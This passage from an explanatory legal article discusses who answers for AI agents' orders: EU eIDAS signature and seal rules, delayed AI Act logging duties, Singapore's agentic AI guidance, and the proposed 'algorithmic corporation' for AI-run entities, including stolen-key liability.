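These provisions would help the hotel collect payment for its rooms, but none of them makes anyone pay for fraud, so the shop would have to rely on the law of negligence, fraud or agency. Arbel and colleagues explain that US law can hold an employer responsible for an employee's wrongdoing in the course of the job, or for carelessness in choosing or supervising the employee. A court might apply similar reasoning to a customer that supervised its agent badly, or to a platform that ignored earlier complaints. In both cases the shop would need evidence of what the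 defendant knew and did, and a signature on an order doesn't contain that evidence.

### The European test of sole control

EU law gives more weight to some signatures than to others. Article 26 of the eIDAS Regulation of 2014 sets four conditions for an "advanced electronic signature":

- It has a unique link to the signatory.
- It can identify the signatory.
- The signatory can, with a high level of confidence, use the signing key under his or her sole control.
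- Anyone can detect a later change to the signed data.

The signatory must be a human. A company uses an "electronic seal" instead, which shows where a document came from and that nobody has changed it. Article 36 sets nearly the same conditions for an advanced seal, but requires only that the company have "control" of the key, rather than "sole control".

| Key | How it would probably fare |
|---|---|
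| Platform key | It could produce the platform's own seal. It can't produce any customer's, because it doesn't identify the customer. |
| Customer or instance key on the platform's machines | The customer's control is doubtful, because the platform could also sign. |
| Instance key in secure hardware that the customer controls | It could produce a customer company's seal, if a certificate ties the key to the company. |

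The regulation lets a specialist provider hold a person's key remotely, under safeguards that keep the person in control, so storing a key on someone else's machine doesn't by itself mean the person has lost control of it. An ordinary agent platform would have to offer comparable safeguards. A person who lets an agent sign without asking is in an even weaker position, since it is hard to say that the person alone controls a key that software uses on its own.

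A signature that fails the test can still count as evidence, since Article 25 bars courts from rejecting an electronic signature solely because it is electronic or falls short of the regulation's highest standard. The test matters most when a customer denies that an order was theirs, because the denial is more believable if others could have used the key.

### Logging duties in the EU and guidance in Singapore

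The EU AI Act will require some companies to keep records that could help decide who was at fault. Article 12 requires "high-risk" AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organisation that uses it to each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. These records should help identify risks and monitor how the system works.

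The duties don't mention signing keys or require a log to distinguish one running copy from another. They also cover only high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so an ordinary shopping or hotel-booking agent would usually fall outside them. Article 21 lets authorities request a provider's logs but gives the shop no such right. If the platform holds the logs, a customer with its own duties under the Act should make sure its contract gives it access to them.

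The EU has also postponed these rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, it delays the bulk of the obligations in Chapter III, the part of the Act that contains the logging duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by another law firm, gives the new dates:

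| Type of high-risk system | New date |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for example in employment, education or migration | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into products that EU safety law regulates | 2 August 2028 |

Singapore addresses agents' identity more directly, but in guidance. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, first issued its framework for agents in January 2026. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* calls that version a best-practice guide. The updated version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), recommends identity management and access controls to make agents' actions traceable and controllable. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* reports that agents should have unique identities tied to a supervising agent or user. An organisation could follow that advice by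 using instance keys, or by giving each agent a unique name in its own records while signing requests with a shared key.

IMDA also warns that responsibility becomes diffuse when several companies contribute to one agent. It advises organisations to define in advance what they and their suppliers must each do. The May 2026 version distinguishes platform providers from the companies that build systems or applications on their platforms. A dispute over the 180 orders would be easier to resolve if the platform and the customer had agreed on their duties before either had a reason to blame the other.

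### A legal entity for AI agents

All these rules place responsibility on a person or company behind the agent. Arbel and colleagues think this will not be enough once agents work for long periods with little supervision. They distinguish "thin" identification, which ties each action to a human who can answer for it, from "thick" identification, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with consistent goals. Thick identification is meant to let the law give the systems themselves a reason to behave well.

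Their proposal for both tasks is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a new kind of legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. It would work as follows:

1. A person forms the A-corp and discloses who owns it. A registry stores its identification number and public keys.
2. The owner gives the A-corp's main signing key to an AI system that acts as manager.
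3. The manager issues limited tokens to other AI systems. One might allow purchases of up to $100, for example, and another might allow reading but no purchases.
4. A shop or bank checks an agent's signature and permissions against the registry.
5. The law treats every action that passes this check as the A-corp's own. The A-corp can't escape by saying that one of its agents exceeded its role.

The A-corp would pay for any harm out of its own property. Its owners would normally lose no more than they had invested, but courts could take their other assets if they had put too little money into the A-corp, mixed its funds with their own or used it to hide a fraud. An owner who ordered the wrongdoing, or a developer who carelessly built a harmful system, would remain personally liable.

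Arbel and colleagues expect the property to influence the AI systems too. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, so an A-corp's managers would avoid actions that might risk those resources, and would share control only with systems that had similar goals. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money and disappear. Nobody has tested this economic argument on a working A-corp. The incentive offers little protection against hijacking, because an agent that follows an attacker's text isn't trying to preserve the A-corp's property.

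Arbel and colleagues would eventually require A-corps for agents that act in public, and would require businesses to check the agents' credentials. They accept that voluntary use would fail in several situations. For example, a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle has no chance to check its credentials, and a buyer of illegal goods may prefer not to. Checks would also need to be compulsory because investigators have no A-corp to pursue when an agent leaves its actions unsigned, as the intrusion at Hugging Face illustrates.

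The proposal is ambiguous about privacy. Arbel and colleagues compare it with a credit card, whose issuer knows the holder's name but doesn't routinely give it to the shop. Yet they want public records of changes in ownership and say that A-corps would publicly tie AI actions to known humans. If anyone can look up the owner, leaving the name out of the credential does very little to protect the owner's privacy.

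### Shared and stolen keys under the A-corp proposal

Agents in the same A-corp could share a key. Suppose the travel agency forms one A-corp for its 30 booking agents. If all 30 use the same key, the hotel can't tell which one placed an order, but it doesn't need to, because the A-corp answers for them all. The proposal's legal purpose therefore requires only a customer key. Separate tokens would still help the agency identify which agent went wrong.

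If the platform formed a single A-corp with one key for all 1,000 customers, the registry would lead to the platform's owners instead of the responsible customer, and one customer's fraud could consume property that the others relied on. Forming a separate A-corp for each customer would solve this only if the platform couldn't sign for them. A platform that hosts the agents and holds the main keys could make any A-corp liable for an order that A-corp never placed.

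The proposal could be harsh on an A-corp whose key is stolen. Arbel and colleagues say that an AI manager would have no legal remedy if it granted broad permissions to a system that misused them, because only the verified action would matter in law. If the same rule applied to theft, the A-corp would be liable for whatever the thief signed. That would give it a reason to guard its keys, but the incentive would fall on the wrong party if the platform held the keys and lost them. The comparison with credit cards suggests a gentler rule, since US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50.

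The shop might not recover its losses in any case. If the thief's orders cost it $25,000 and the A-corp owned $10,000, the shop would be $15,000 short unless a court made someone else pay. A deliberate fraudster could keep an A-corp nearly empty and form another after each attack. Arbel and colleagues expect registration and capital costs to discourage this, but a $500 requirement wouldn't stop someone who earns $5,000 from every attack. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, whose work they dispute, wanted to ban companies run by algorithms because he thought criminals would have the most use for them. A large enough capital requirement or compulsory insurance would partly answer his objection, but would make A-corps too expensive for some of the small, honest customers who would also have to use them.
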